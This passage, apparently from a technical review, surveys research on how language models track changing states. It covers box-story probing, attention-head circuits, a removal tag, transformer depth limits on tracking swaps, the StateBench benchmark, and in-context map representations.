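These behavioural tests showed that some models could track objects, but not how they did it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the mechanism in three open-weight models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

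If a model updates the whole situation as it reads, its activations at the end of the story should encode the contents of every box, not just the one in the question. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the last token, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

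In CodeLlama, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects mentioned in the story (chance is about 12 percent). The probes for the named box were right almost 90 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). Llama showed the same pattern.

The record might instead be spread across the story, with the box number in each instruction encoding that box's contents so far. Tang and colleagues also probed the model at these box numbers. For CodeLlama, only 13 percent of the objects that these probes placed in a box were actually there, and for Llama, 15 percent were. For probes at CodeLlama's last token, the figure was 57 percent.

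This test covered only the final layer, which is a weakness because edits to chess networks worked much better in the middle layers than in the last. In a related test, Tang and colleagues used probes to try to read earlier removals from the activations at later instructions, but the probes did little better than chance.

A model that keeps no running record could still apply the instructions in order, one layer after another, once it reaches the question. In the story above, earlier layers would represent Box 1 with only the key, later layers would add the spoon, and the last layers would add the coin. Tang and colleagues trained probes for the box's earlier contents. These probes were less accurate than the probes for the final contents but did best at about the same layers, so the model seems to gather all the relevant instructions in parallel.

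*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of story, in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. A carried object can move without being mentioned again. If Mary takes a ball and walks to the garden, the ball is in the garden too.

Liu recorded the activations of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B at the full stop of every sentence. A linear probe on these activations located objects correctly 42.0 percent of the time. Liu then built a decoder with a memory of its own. It estimates each person's location $P$ and each object's holder $H$, carries these estimates from sentence to sentence, and finds the object's location $O$ with a fixed rule:

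$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,\,t} & \text{if someone holds the object,} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does.} \end{cases}$$

This decoder was right 98.1 percent of the time, and 97.3 percent when it could use only the story so far.

The activations at each full stop therefore clearly encode what has just happened, but a simple probe recovers much less about where everything now is. The decoder supplies the memory and the rule. When Liu removed the memory, accuracy on people's locations fell from 98.7 to 50.9 percent. A record of the current locations could still exist at other tokens or in a form these probes can't read, but Liu's results are what one would expect if the model combines the events only later.

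### Looking up what is in a box

Tang and colleagues then traced how CodeLlama finds an object that an instruction has put into a box. They ran the model on a story and on a copy with different objects, then swapped in the output of one attention head at a time (attention consists of many heads running in parallel). A head mattered if swapping its output lowered the probability of the correct object.

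The attention heads work in sequence. Some heads act at the box number in an earlier sentence, where they record the position of the object that goes with that box. Other heads act at the same number in the question, where they attend to the earlier mention and copy the position. Heads at the last token copy the position from there, and later heads use it to find the object and copy its name.

Most of this chain carries an object's position in the list, not its name. Tang and colleagues showed this by taking activations from a second story, which had different objects in a different order, and inserting them into the model's run on the first story. The model then named the first story's object at the position encoded in the second story's activations. The model used the same directions in activation space to represent the positions of objects from the opening and objects put in later, although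 some of the heads differed.

The chain often produced only part of the answer. In stories with a single "put" instruction, the first object CodeLlama listed was right 91 percent of the time, but its full list was right only 19 percent of the time. It usually listed either the box's original contents or the new ones, but not both.

### The removal tag

Removal is harder to handle by lookup, because searching the story above for Box 2 still finds the cup. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for possible answers with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story but raised the removed object's score much less, so it fell in the ranking.

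An object also fell in the ranking when it was removed from a box other than the one in the question. This effect was weaker, but it suggested that the model partly treats a removed object as gone from the whole story.

To find the source, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. The probes could detect a removal at two places in the instruction: the object's name and the box number. The researchers then erased this information at one place at a time with

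$$h' = h - Ph,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $Ph$ is the part of it that lies along the directions the probe reads.

Erasing the information at the object's name in an early layer made the model include the object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore relies on a tag that marks the object as removed but doesn't specify the box. The original box stories could not show this because each object appears in them only once, so an object removed from its box is also gone from the story.

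Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three new kinds in which such a tag should cause mistakes:

- **Impossible removal.** The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Shared name.** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **Return.** An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

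The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag restored it in those cases.

| Story | CodeLlama, left out | CodeLlama, restored | Llama, left out | Llama, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible removal | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Shared name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Return | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The shared-name stories are the clearest evidence. In the impossible removals, a human reader might also assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant the hat in Box 3. The two models differ on the return stories. Llama almost always got them right, so it must take some account of the order of the instructions, which a permanent tag on the object would not allow. Its repair rate on these stories means little, because 1 percent of 300 stories is about three.

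The repair also depends on information that a working system would not have. Tang and colleagues applied it only where the model had already failed, and reported the layer where it worked best. If it were applied to every story, it would bring back objects that really had left the box. Like the edit that reinforced the correct position in the Manhattan network, it helps identify a cause but is not a general fix.

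### How well the models did the task

The main experiments used a bare prompt that contained only the story and the start of the answer. Both larger models did badly with it. After one change to the box, CodeLlama gave the exact contents 13 percent of the time, even when boxes that ended up empty are excluded. Llama scored 29 percent with the bare prompt, but 91 percent when the prompt began with instructions and two solved examples. After seven changes, it scored 26 percent with the bare prompt and 57 percent with the longer one.

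Tang and colleagues partly dealt with this by analysing mostly stories where the model's answer, or at least its first object, was correct. But a model could use one method when the prompt has no examples and another when examples show it what to do. In most of the models they checked, removing an object from an unrelated box still lowered that object's rank when the prompt included examples. The effect had been stronger for boxes close together in the list, but this pattern largely disappeared in CodeLlama when examples were added. Tang and colleagues accept that examples may change the mechanism.

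The models also had to answer without a chain of thought, so the experiments don't cover models that write down the contents of the boxes as they go.

### Stories that people can follow

The box stories are unlike most writing, and few people could follow seven boxes through 12 instructions without notes. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used more natural stories and compared models with people. In a typical story, a woman tidying her room puts a pen in a box and notices a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where the coin is.

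Forty-eight people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When choosing between two answers, they were right 79.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from 89 percent with one object in one place to 76 percent with three objects in three places. The order in which the objects appeared made no significant difference, so people seemed to struggle more with the complexity of the situation than with remembering early sentences.

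Drożdż and Heilbron tested the models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations. In one, the character later picks up the object from the right place, and in the other, from a wrong one. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 53.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. The 410-million-parameter version reached the human level, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6 percent. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, were almost perfect.

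Familiar associations, such as keys being in drawers, don't explain these scores. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points when the stories used invented words or had a character put a volcano or justice into a basket.

On the box stories, by contrast, earlier open-weight models had needed at least seven billion parameters and a great deal of training on code to track the contents robustly. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that those requirements reflect the format of the box task. To answer a question about a box, a model must find everything that went in, leave out everything that came out and list exactly what remains. A question about the coin only requires it to prefer the one correct place to one alternative.

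The new stories may also be easier than they look. In the examples Drożdż and Heilbron published, the last sentence to mention an object also names the place where it ends up, so a model can answer by finding that sentence and copying the place. Nothing disappears in these examples, and nobody carries a bag with things inside to another room.

A model could therefore reach high accuracy on these stories with the look-up method that Tang and colleagues found. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that the method can't be determined from output scores.

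This also affects the comparison with people, because a transformer can attend to every earlier word while it answers, whereas the participants had to rely on memory. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they could easily follow the boxes themselves with the text in front of them. The result still shows that small models can follow simple stories, but the comparison behind "exceeds human performance" is partly between looking something up and remembering it.

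The form of the question also affects how accurately models answer. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised the accuracy of their written answers by up to 52 percentage points. It did not improve their choices between continuations, where the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. A small model may have the information needed to locate an object but be unable to state the location when asked.

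### Seating puzzles

A story can also leave the situation partly open, so that the state is a set of possibilities. Vafa and colleagues tested this case by giving seating puzzles to eight large language models. Three people sit in a row of three seats, which allows six arrangements, and each clue rules some of them out.

Suppose one list contains only the clue that A is in seat 2, and another contains only the clue that B is two seats away from C. The second clue puts B and C at the ends, so A is in the middle. Both lists therefore leave the same two arrangements, BAC and CAB. After either list, B could be in seat 1, but C could not be in seat 2. The compression test checks whether a model judges the same further clues to be possible after both lists.

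| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper is inconsistent about the best compression score. According to the main text, no model scores above 40 percent, and according to the appendix, none scores above 0.35, but the table lists 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. Both limits hold for the other seven models.

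GPT-4 scored 1.00 on puzzles with only one possible arrangement, but 0.21 on the compression test, where it had to work out what could still be true given at most two clues. Those clues usually leave several arrangements open, which makes the task harder even for a careful reasoner.

The scoring also makes occasional mistakes look severe, because a case fails if the two verdicts differ on any one of five further clues. If mismatches were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that its two verdicts agreed on about 73 percent of individual clues ($0.73^5 \approx 0.21$). A model that judged each clue correctly 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the same score. GPT-4 may therefore have represented the possibilities in roughly the same way after both lists but made frequent mistakes in applying them. However, five clues can miss some disagreements, so the true rate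 of full agreement was probably below 0.21.

The models could reason in writing before each verdict, so these scores also reflect the quality of that reasoning. With only six arrangements, a model can list them all and cross out the ones each clue excludes, but these older models often failed to do the equivalent.

### Does assembling an answer count?

The definition of a state representation doesn't require it to exist before a question is asked. Othello-GPT also works out its board from all the moves in parallel, and few would deny that it represents the board. In the box stories, the contents of the named box can be read from the model's activations at the last token, and editing the information they are derived from changes the answer.

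Looking things up is also a sensible method for a transformer, which keeps the activations for the whole text available. If the question concerned only one of the seven boxes, most of a summary of all seven would be unused.

The argument against calling this a state is that a state includes everything that affects what can happen next, and the last token holds information about only one box. Othello-GPT's activations represent the whole board after every move. This difference may come from the tasks, since the legal moves in Othello depend on discs all over the board at every turn, while the next word of a box story seldom depends on what the other boxes contain. Tang and colleagues also point out that with a running record, a model could read off the contents of any box without searching the story again.

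Late assembly need not make a model's answers inconsistent, though. Suppose one story starts with a pill only in Box 3, and another starts with pills in Box 0 and Box 3, then removes the one in Box 0. Both end in the same state, so a coherent representation would lead to the same answer about Box 3. CodeLlama left the pill out in 56 percent of stories like the second and Llama in 27 percent, an error that the first story, which has no removal, should not cause. The removal tag causes most of these errors, since erasing it usually restored the pill. A model that matched each removal to the right box could answer correctly after both stories and still assemble the state only after the question is asked.

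## Long chains of updates: what transformers can and cannot track

In the box stories, the instructions name the objects that move, so a model can often find an object by looking up the sentences that mention it. This works less well when the instructions name only places. For example, five cups might stand in a row with a ball under each while someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time.

| After | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
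|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swapping cups 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swapping cups 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swapping cups 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

The instructions don't mention the balls, so one needs the result of the first swap to know that the second moves ball A. The final order depends on every swap and on the sequence in which they are made. Leaving out the first swap would exchange A and C in the final order, and making the first two swaps in reverse would give E, D, A, B, C.

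Five objects can be arranged in only 120 orders, far fewer than the possible positions on a chessboard. But in 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington showed how to translate the task of following any finite automaton into rearrangements of five objects. Researchers therefore use tracking these rearrangements as a stand-in for the hardest kind of state tracking.

Small changes in format can make such a task easier or harder. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that stories in which people trade coins belong to the hardest class, though the original box stories don't. Chess also belongs to it when the notation gives only the start and end squares of each move. The proof places a black rook and four black queens on the back row and makes two of them trade places in 12 moves, half of them waiting moves by White. Standard chess notation,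 which names the piece, may be easier to follow.

### One layer per swap, or a tree

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The most direct way to follow the cups is to apply one swap per layer, so a 32-layer network could follow 32 swaps.

A transformer can go much further by combining swaps before working out where any ball is. Swapping cups 1 and 3 and then cups 3 and 5 moves the ball in cup 1 to cup 5, the ball in cup 5 to cup 3 and the ball in cup 3 to cup 1, whichever balls they are. If each $a_i$ is one rearrangement, then

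$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).$$

The network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so ten rounds cover 1,024. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can follow any finite automaton this way. They call any correct method a "shortcut" if it needs far fewer layers than there are updates.

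Some shortcuts need no extra layers for longer inputs. A single layer can tell whether a light is on after any number of switch presses, because attention can count the presses in one step and the rest of the layer can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues also found a two-layer method for tracking a lift that ignores impossible moves, which works for any number of floors and any length of journey. A fixed number of layers is also enough to track swaps among up to four objects.

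For five objects, nobody knows a fixed-depth method, and probably none exists. Transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, when each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class that circuits of simpler gates can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. So if the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five objects through swap sequences of every length. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

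The positive result is also limited, because the width of the network in Liu and colleagues' construction grows with the number of states. That width is manageable for the 120 orders of five balls, but not for the 21 million states of the Manhattan task or the far more numerous states of chess. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size can track the state in either domain.

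### How far a given depth reaches

A model that people actually use has a fixed depth and inputs of limited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how long those inputs can be. For an input of $n$ tokens, their construction needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because they leave out the rounding. Either way, a modest increase in depth makes the theoretical limit irrelevant for most inputs.

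They then measured how far trained networks get. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded the last position at which the best network of each shape was at least 95 percent accurate. Results for networks with 6 to 24 layers closely fitted

$$\text{layers} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8.$$

Each doubling of the length therefore took about five more layers. On this line, six layers reach about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements, so widening the network from 128 to 1,024 numbers raised the limit from 9 rearrangements to about 30. This agrees with the Manhattan experiments, where extra layers improved performance much more than extra width.

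Recurrent networks don't have this problem, because they update a running summary after every token. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple one-layer recurrent network tracked five objects at every sequence length they tested.

Reading one token at a time is not enough by itself, though. Mamba, one of the networks in the orbit study, also keeps a running summary, but it belongs to a family called state-space models, which update the summary $h$ by a restricted formula:

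$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

In Mamba, the matrix $A_t$ only rescales each number in the summary separately. Rescalings have the same combined effect in any order, but the order of swaps matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba has the same theoretical limit as transformers. In their experiments, both needed more layers for longer sequences, even on an easier puzzle that fixed-depth circuits can solve, so models may not learn a shortcut even where one exists.

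### Two methods that networks learn

A result about what a network could compute doesn't show what it will learn in training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of transformers they had trained to track rearrangements of three or five objects. In most experiments, they took a Pythia language model with 160 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 rearrangements, giving it the correct order of the objects after every step.

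To find out how a network computed the final order, the researchers ran it on a sequence and on a copy with a different first rearrangement. During the second run, they restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, and checked whether the original answer came back. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the span of rearrangements the network has combined. It would have grown steadily if the network applied one rearrangement per layer. Linear probes at deeper layers also recovered the final order for exponentially longer sequences.

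Some networks used only this tree-like method. Others combined it with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. In these networks, some attention heads in early layers attended mostly to the odd rearrangements. Counting the odd rearrangements shows whether the final order is even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders. The network then used a tree-like method to choose among the remaining orders. With three objects, a probe on about the second layer gave the right order a probability of one third, as expected if the layer contained only the parity.

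Li and colleagues found no network that applied the rearrangements one by one, and none that used a purely fixed-depth method, although such a method exists for three objects. Their tests can rule out a method, but a network that passes may still differ in detail from the idealised version of that method.

The middle layers of a tree-like network hold the combined effect of recent rearrangements. The complete order appears only once the tree includes every rearrangement back to the start, so for a long sequence, a probe on a middle layer would miss a state that the network later computes correctly.

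Chance plays a large part in which method a network learns. Changing only the order of the training examples could change the method. The network's design and starting weights also mattered, but its size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models that had already been trained on text usually learned the pure tree, while those that started from random weights usually learned the parity method.

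Earlier training on a related task could determine which method a network learned. Networks first trained to predict parity later used the parity method, even if they were Pythia models pretrained on text. Those first trained to predict tokens in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the pure tree, but random documents had no such effect.

Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly. In pure tree networks, accuracy on the order and on its parity collapsed at the same length. In parity networks, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did, so the network could still narrow the answer to the correct half of the possible orders when it could no longer identify the exact one. The pure tree method generally worked on longer sequences and took less training to learn.

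Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest one reason for such failures. They trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 steps, and the best of 20 runs was more than 99 percent accurate on each automaton, including one that tracks swaps of five objects. But a transformer that had learned to track parity made mistakes when the number of switch presses was unusual for its training data, while recurrent networks did not. The transformer had apparently learned which of the counts in its training data were odd, rather than a rule that works for any count. Its representation therefore depended on the count, which is not part of the state.

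Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both gave their networks the correct state after each step, which ordinary text doesn't provide. When Liu and colleagues revealed the state of the five-object puzzle only occasionally, transformers could fail to learn the puzzle, but recurrent networks still learned it.

### StateBench

Tracking swaps among five objects is the hardest case, and many everyday tasks require simpler state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark with four tiers of difficulty, which can be illustrated with a program's variables.

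| Tier | Type of update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Write once | Set x to 4 and never change it |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite with a given value | Set x to 4, later set x to 2 |
| Soluble | Change a value by using its old value | Add 5 to x |
| General finite | Copy or swap between variables | Let x and y trade values |

The tiers are based on a theorem that any finite automaton can be built from simple components, much as whole numbers can be built from primes. When each update overwrites x, the model only has to find the latest assignment. When the updates are additions, it has to compute their sum, which attention can do in parallel. Swaps among five or more variables have the same structure as the cup puzzle.

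The paper proves that an idealised transformer, whose numerical precision may grow slowly with input length, can solve only the first three tiers, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A more realistic transformer with fixed precision can solve only the write-once tier correctly at every input length.

It compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a table of numbers by multiplying it by the matrix

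$$I - \beta\, k k^{\top}$$

and then adding new content. Here $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $k$ is a vector of length one that picks out what to change, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplication erases the old content in the direction of $k$, so the network can overwrite it. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

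which swaps two entries. A version that allows $\beta$ up to 2 can in theory solve all four tiers.

To keep the tiers comparable, the researchers generated problems with swaps and then replaced the swaps with simpler updates in the same places. They trained networks of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on problems with up to 64,000.

Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting problems at the lengths they had trained on. On longer problems, transformers without position information got worse immediately, while those with it kept working up to about ten times the training length. Transformers did not fully learn the swap problems even at the training lengths. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet solved the first three tiers at every length. Both were also perfect on swap problems at the training lengths. The version with $\beta$ limited to 1 failed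 on swap problems just beyond those lengths, while the other version kept working up to about ten times the training length. Hybrids that mix attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone.

The researchers also tested models that had not trained on StateBench. Two of these, Olmo 3 and Olmo-3-Hybrid, were open models with seven billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a transformer, while Olmo-3-Hybrid contains the stronger kind of Gated DeltaNet layer. Both models chose among five possible final states, apparently without writing any reasoning first. Even with the text format that suited it best out of six, each model scored about 90 percent on overwriting problems and did worse on long ones. On swap problems, both performed at chance at every length, from eight assignments up.

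Theoretical limits don't explain that last result. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula requires only 17 layers for eight updates, and the hybrid should be able to solve swap problems of any length. Evidently, neither model had learned to solve these problems from training on ordinary text.

Four closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On self-referential and swap problems, their accuracy declined as the input grew longer and fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An input of 10,000 tokens contains several hundred assignments. No open or closed model robustly solved even the third tier without training on StateBench.

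The paper calls the closed models "frontier reasoning LLMs" but doesn't report how much reasoning the researchers allowed. A model that could write a new table after every assignment would need to apply only one update at a time. If the models had plenty of room to reason, they failed at keeping a long written record accurate, but if they had little, their failures mostly reflect limits on what a model can compute internally.

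### Is feed-forward depth the root problem?

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that the main weakness is the feed-forward design, in which information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. If a new state depends on the previous state and the latest token, the network has to compute it in a later layer than the one where it computed the previous state. The state moves up the stack with each update until no layers remain.

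A second difficulty arises long before that. Suppose a story says that Fred took a day off, picked up his fishing pole and drove to the bank. If the network identifies "bank" as a river bank only in its sixth layer, the first five layers can't use that meaning when they process later words. A question about a cash machine may then trigger the financial meaning instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake in 2025, first advising on footwear for a river bank and then saying that the bank probably had a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues note that it sometimes answered correctly and that newer models are much less likely to make the error.

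In their other example, a guessing game, Gemini 3 in its fast mode had to think of a number between 1 and 100. It indicated that the number was lower than 41 but also higher than 70. It could have avoided this contradiction by rereading its earlier answers, so the failure need not come from a shortage of layers.

One proposed remedy is to run the same layers repeatedly. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that the number of repetitions need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length, even for nested structures such as brackets within brackets, if the input also contains enough blank tokens as working space. In its experiments, repetition and blank tokens helped only modestly. Mozer and colleagues object that repeating layers only makes the stack of layers taller, so the state still eventually runs out of layers.

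Mozer and colleagues prefer connections that carry information from later layers back to earlier ones as the network reads. The drawback is that a network with such connections has to process the tokens of a training text in order, whereas a transformer can process them all at once. The researchers write that tracking any kind of state without limit requires this sequential training. That claim seems too strong for finite automata, since they also describe a relative of Gated DeltaNet that trains in parallel and can track states that transformers cannot.

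### Writing the state down

Chain of thought already lets a model feed the output of its last layer back into its first. To follow the cups, the model can write their order after every swap, so each step requires only the latest order and the next swap. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity this way, while encouraging them to attend to recent tokens. These transformers remained accurate on sequences longer than those in training, where ordinary transformers failed.

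The written record has to grow with the task. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the theoretical limit does not change if the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length. But letting the number of layers grow logarithmically removes the limit for finite automata. Writing out the new order after each swap works, but thousands of swaps then take thousands of steps, and a single error can make every later order wrong.

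A record also helps only if the model uses it. In another round of the guessing game, Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that its number was 42. When the user guessed 42, the model answered "lower".

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make without effort, such as working out which meaning of "bank" is intended. Their objection concerns efficiency and resemblance to human thought, and it leaves open whether a model can track the state by writing it down.

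### How often tasks need long chains

Ordinary tasks may rarely require long chains of dependent updates. As Mozer and colleagues acknowledge, a transformer can often search the text instead of tracking the state. It can also store parts of the state separately, so the locations of two people in a story don't have to form one long chain.

Computer code is a likely exception. The StateBench researchers took Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark and measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median share is 8 percent for write-once and overwriting problems and about 75 percent for the two harder tiers. The Python functions clustered near both extremes, so the output of some real programs depends on nearly every step. But the measure doesn't distinguish self-reference from swaps, so it doesn't show how often programs need the hardest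 kind of tracking.

### Limits for small and large models

The theoretical limit applies to every transformer of fixed depth, however many parameters it has. Large models have an advantage in practice because they tend to be deeper. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, ten times as many as Othello-GPT, so it could in principle follow far longer chains. But the results on the seven-billion-parameter models show that a general model may use very little of this capacity.

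Both groups also fail on sequences longer than those in their training data. Transformers trained only on rearrangements or on StateBench failed this way, as did the seven-billion-parameter models on overwriting problems. The closed models also did worse as length increased, though the cause is harder to identify without knowing how they reasoned.

It remains unclear whether network depth explains chess failures over long games. A game of 100 moves is short by these formulas, but they assume a network wide enough to represent every possible state. No network is that wide for chess, so a model has to store the board piece by piece, and the theorems don't determine how many layers that takes.

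## Maps learned within a prompt: encoded but not always used

A prompt can describe a layout that exists nowhere else, such as the street plan of an invented town. The model's weights can't contain that layout, so any map of it has to form in the activations as the model reads. Open-weight models do form such maps, much as Llama's activations came to reflect the distribution behind a list of numbers. But they often fail to use a map for anything except continuing the list in the prompt that produced it.

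### A grid hidden in a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated prompts by taking a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours and listing each word reached, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The prompts didn't mention the grid, and the words' ordinary meanings gave no clue to their positions.

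Park and colleagues gave these lists to Llama-3.1-8B and added up the probability it assigned to the current word's neighbours. As the list grew, this total rose slowly at first and then quickly. They also averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the plot for a late layer showed the grid. In a similar test, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

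Strong associations from training were harder to displace. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest directions in the model's activations still showed the usual order of the days, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model came to predict the new neighbours, so its predictions did not simply follow the strongest pattern in its activations.

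To measure how well the activations match a layout, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words, so it is low when neighbours lie close together. Later studies divide it by the sum for all pairs, so that enlarging the whole map doesn't change the score:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\text{neighbouring pairs}} \|h_i - h_j\|^2}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \|h_i - h_j\|^2}.$$

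Suppose a two-by-two grid has "apple" and "car" in the top row and "bird" and "sand" below them. It has four neighbouring pairs and two diagonal ones. If all four representations are equally far apart, the energy is $4/6 \approx 0.67$. If they form a square in the right order, with sides of length 1, each neighbouring pair contributes 1 and each diagonal pair contributes 2, so the energy is $4/8 = 0.5$. Swapping "car" and "sand" on that square raises the energy to $6/8 = 0.75$.

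In Llama, the undivided energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the layout and then uses it to predict.

They also ran a small causal test, changing the last word's coordinates on the map to those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 17 percent of the time without an edit, 57 percent when they changed two coordinates, and 68 percent when they changed three. They describe this as some causal effect, but not a full explanation of the predictions.

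### Is the map a by-product of copying?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit uses two types of attention head to copy from earlier text. Previous-token heads mark each token with the one before it. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current token and predict whatever followed them. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears.

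Copying of this kind always gives a valid answer, because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours on the grid. The four-by-four grid allows 48 steps, so a walk of 1,400 words includes each one about 29 times. A model could therefore predict well without knowing that the words form a grid.

To test this, the ICLR Blogposts analysis switched off selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which normally reached an accuracy of about 0.90. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 0.30, and the grid in the plot lost its shape. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell to about 0.40, but the plot still showed the grid, so the model can encode the map and still predict badly.

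The same analysis suggests where the map comes from. Previous-token heads mix a little of the preceding word into each word's activations, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Applying this formula once to random vectors was enough to make a four-by-four grid appear in the plot.

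The two-by-two grid shows why. If the four words start with vectors of length one at right angles to each other, every squared distance is 2 and the energy is 0.67. After one round of mixing, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and still 2 between diagonal pairs. The vectors now form a perfect square with an energy of 0.5, although the mixing involved no inference about the layout.

A fall in energy therefore can't show that the model is using a map. The causal test by Park and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because moving the activations for "apple" towards those for "sand" might just make the induction heads retrieve what followed "sand".

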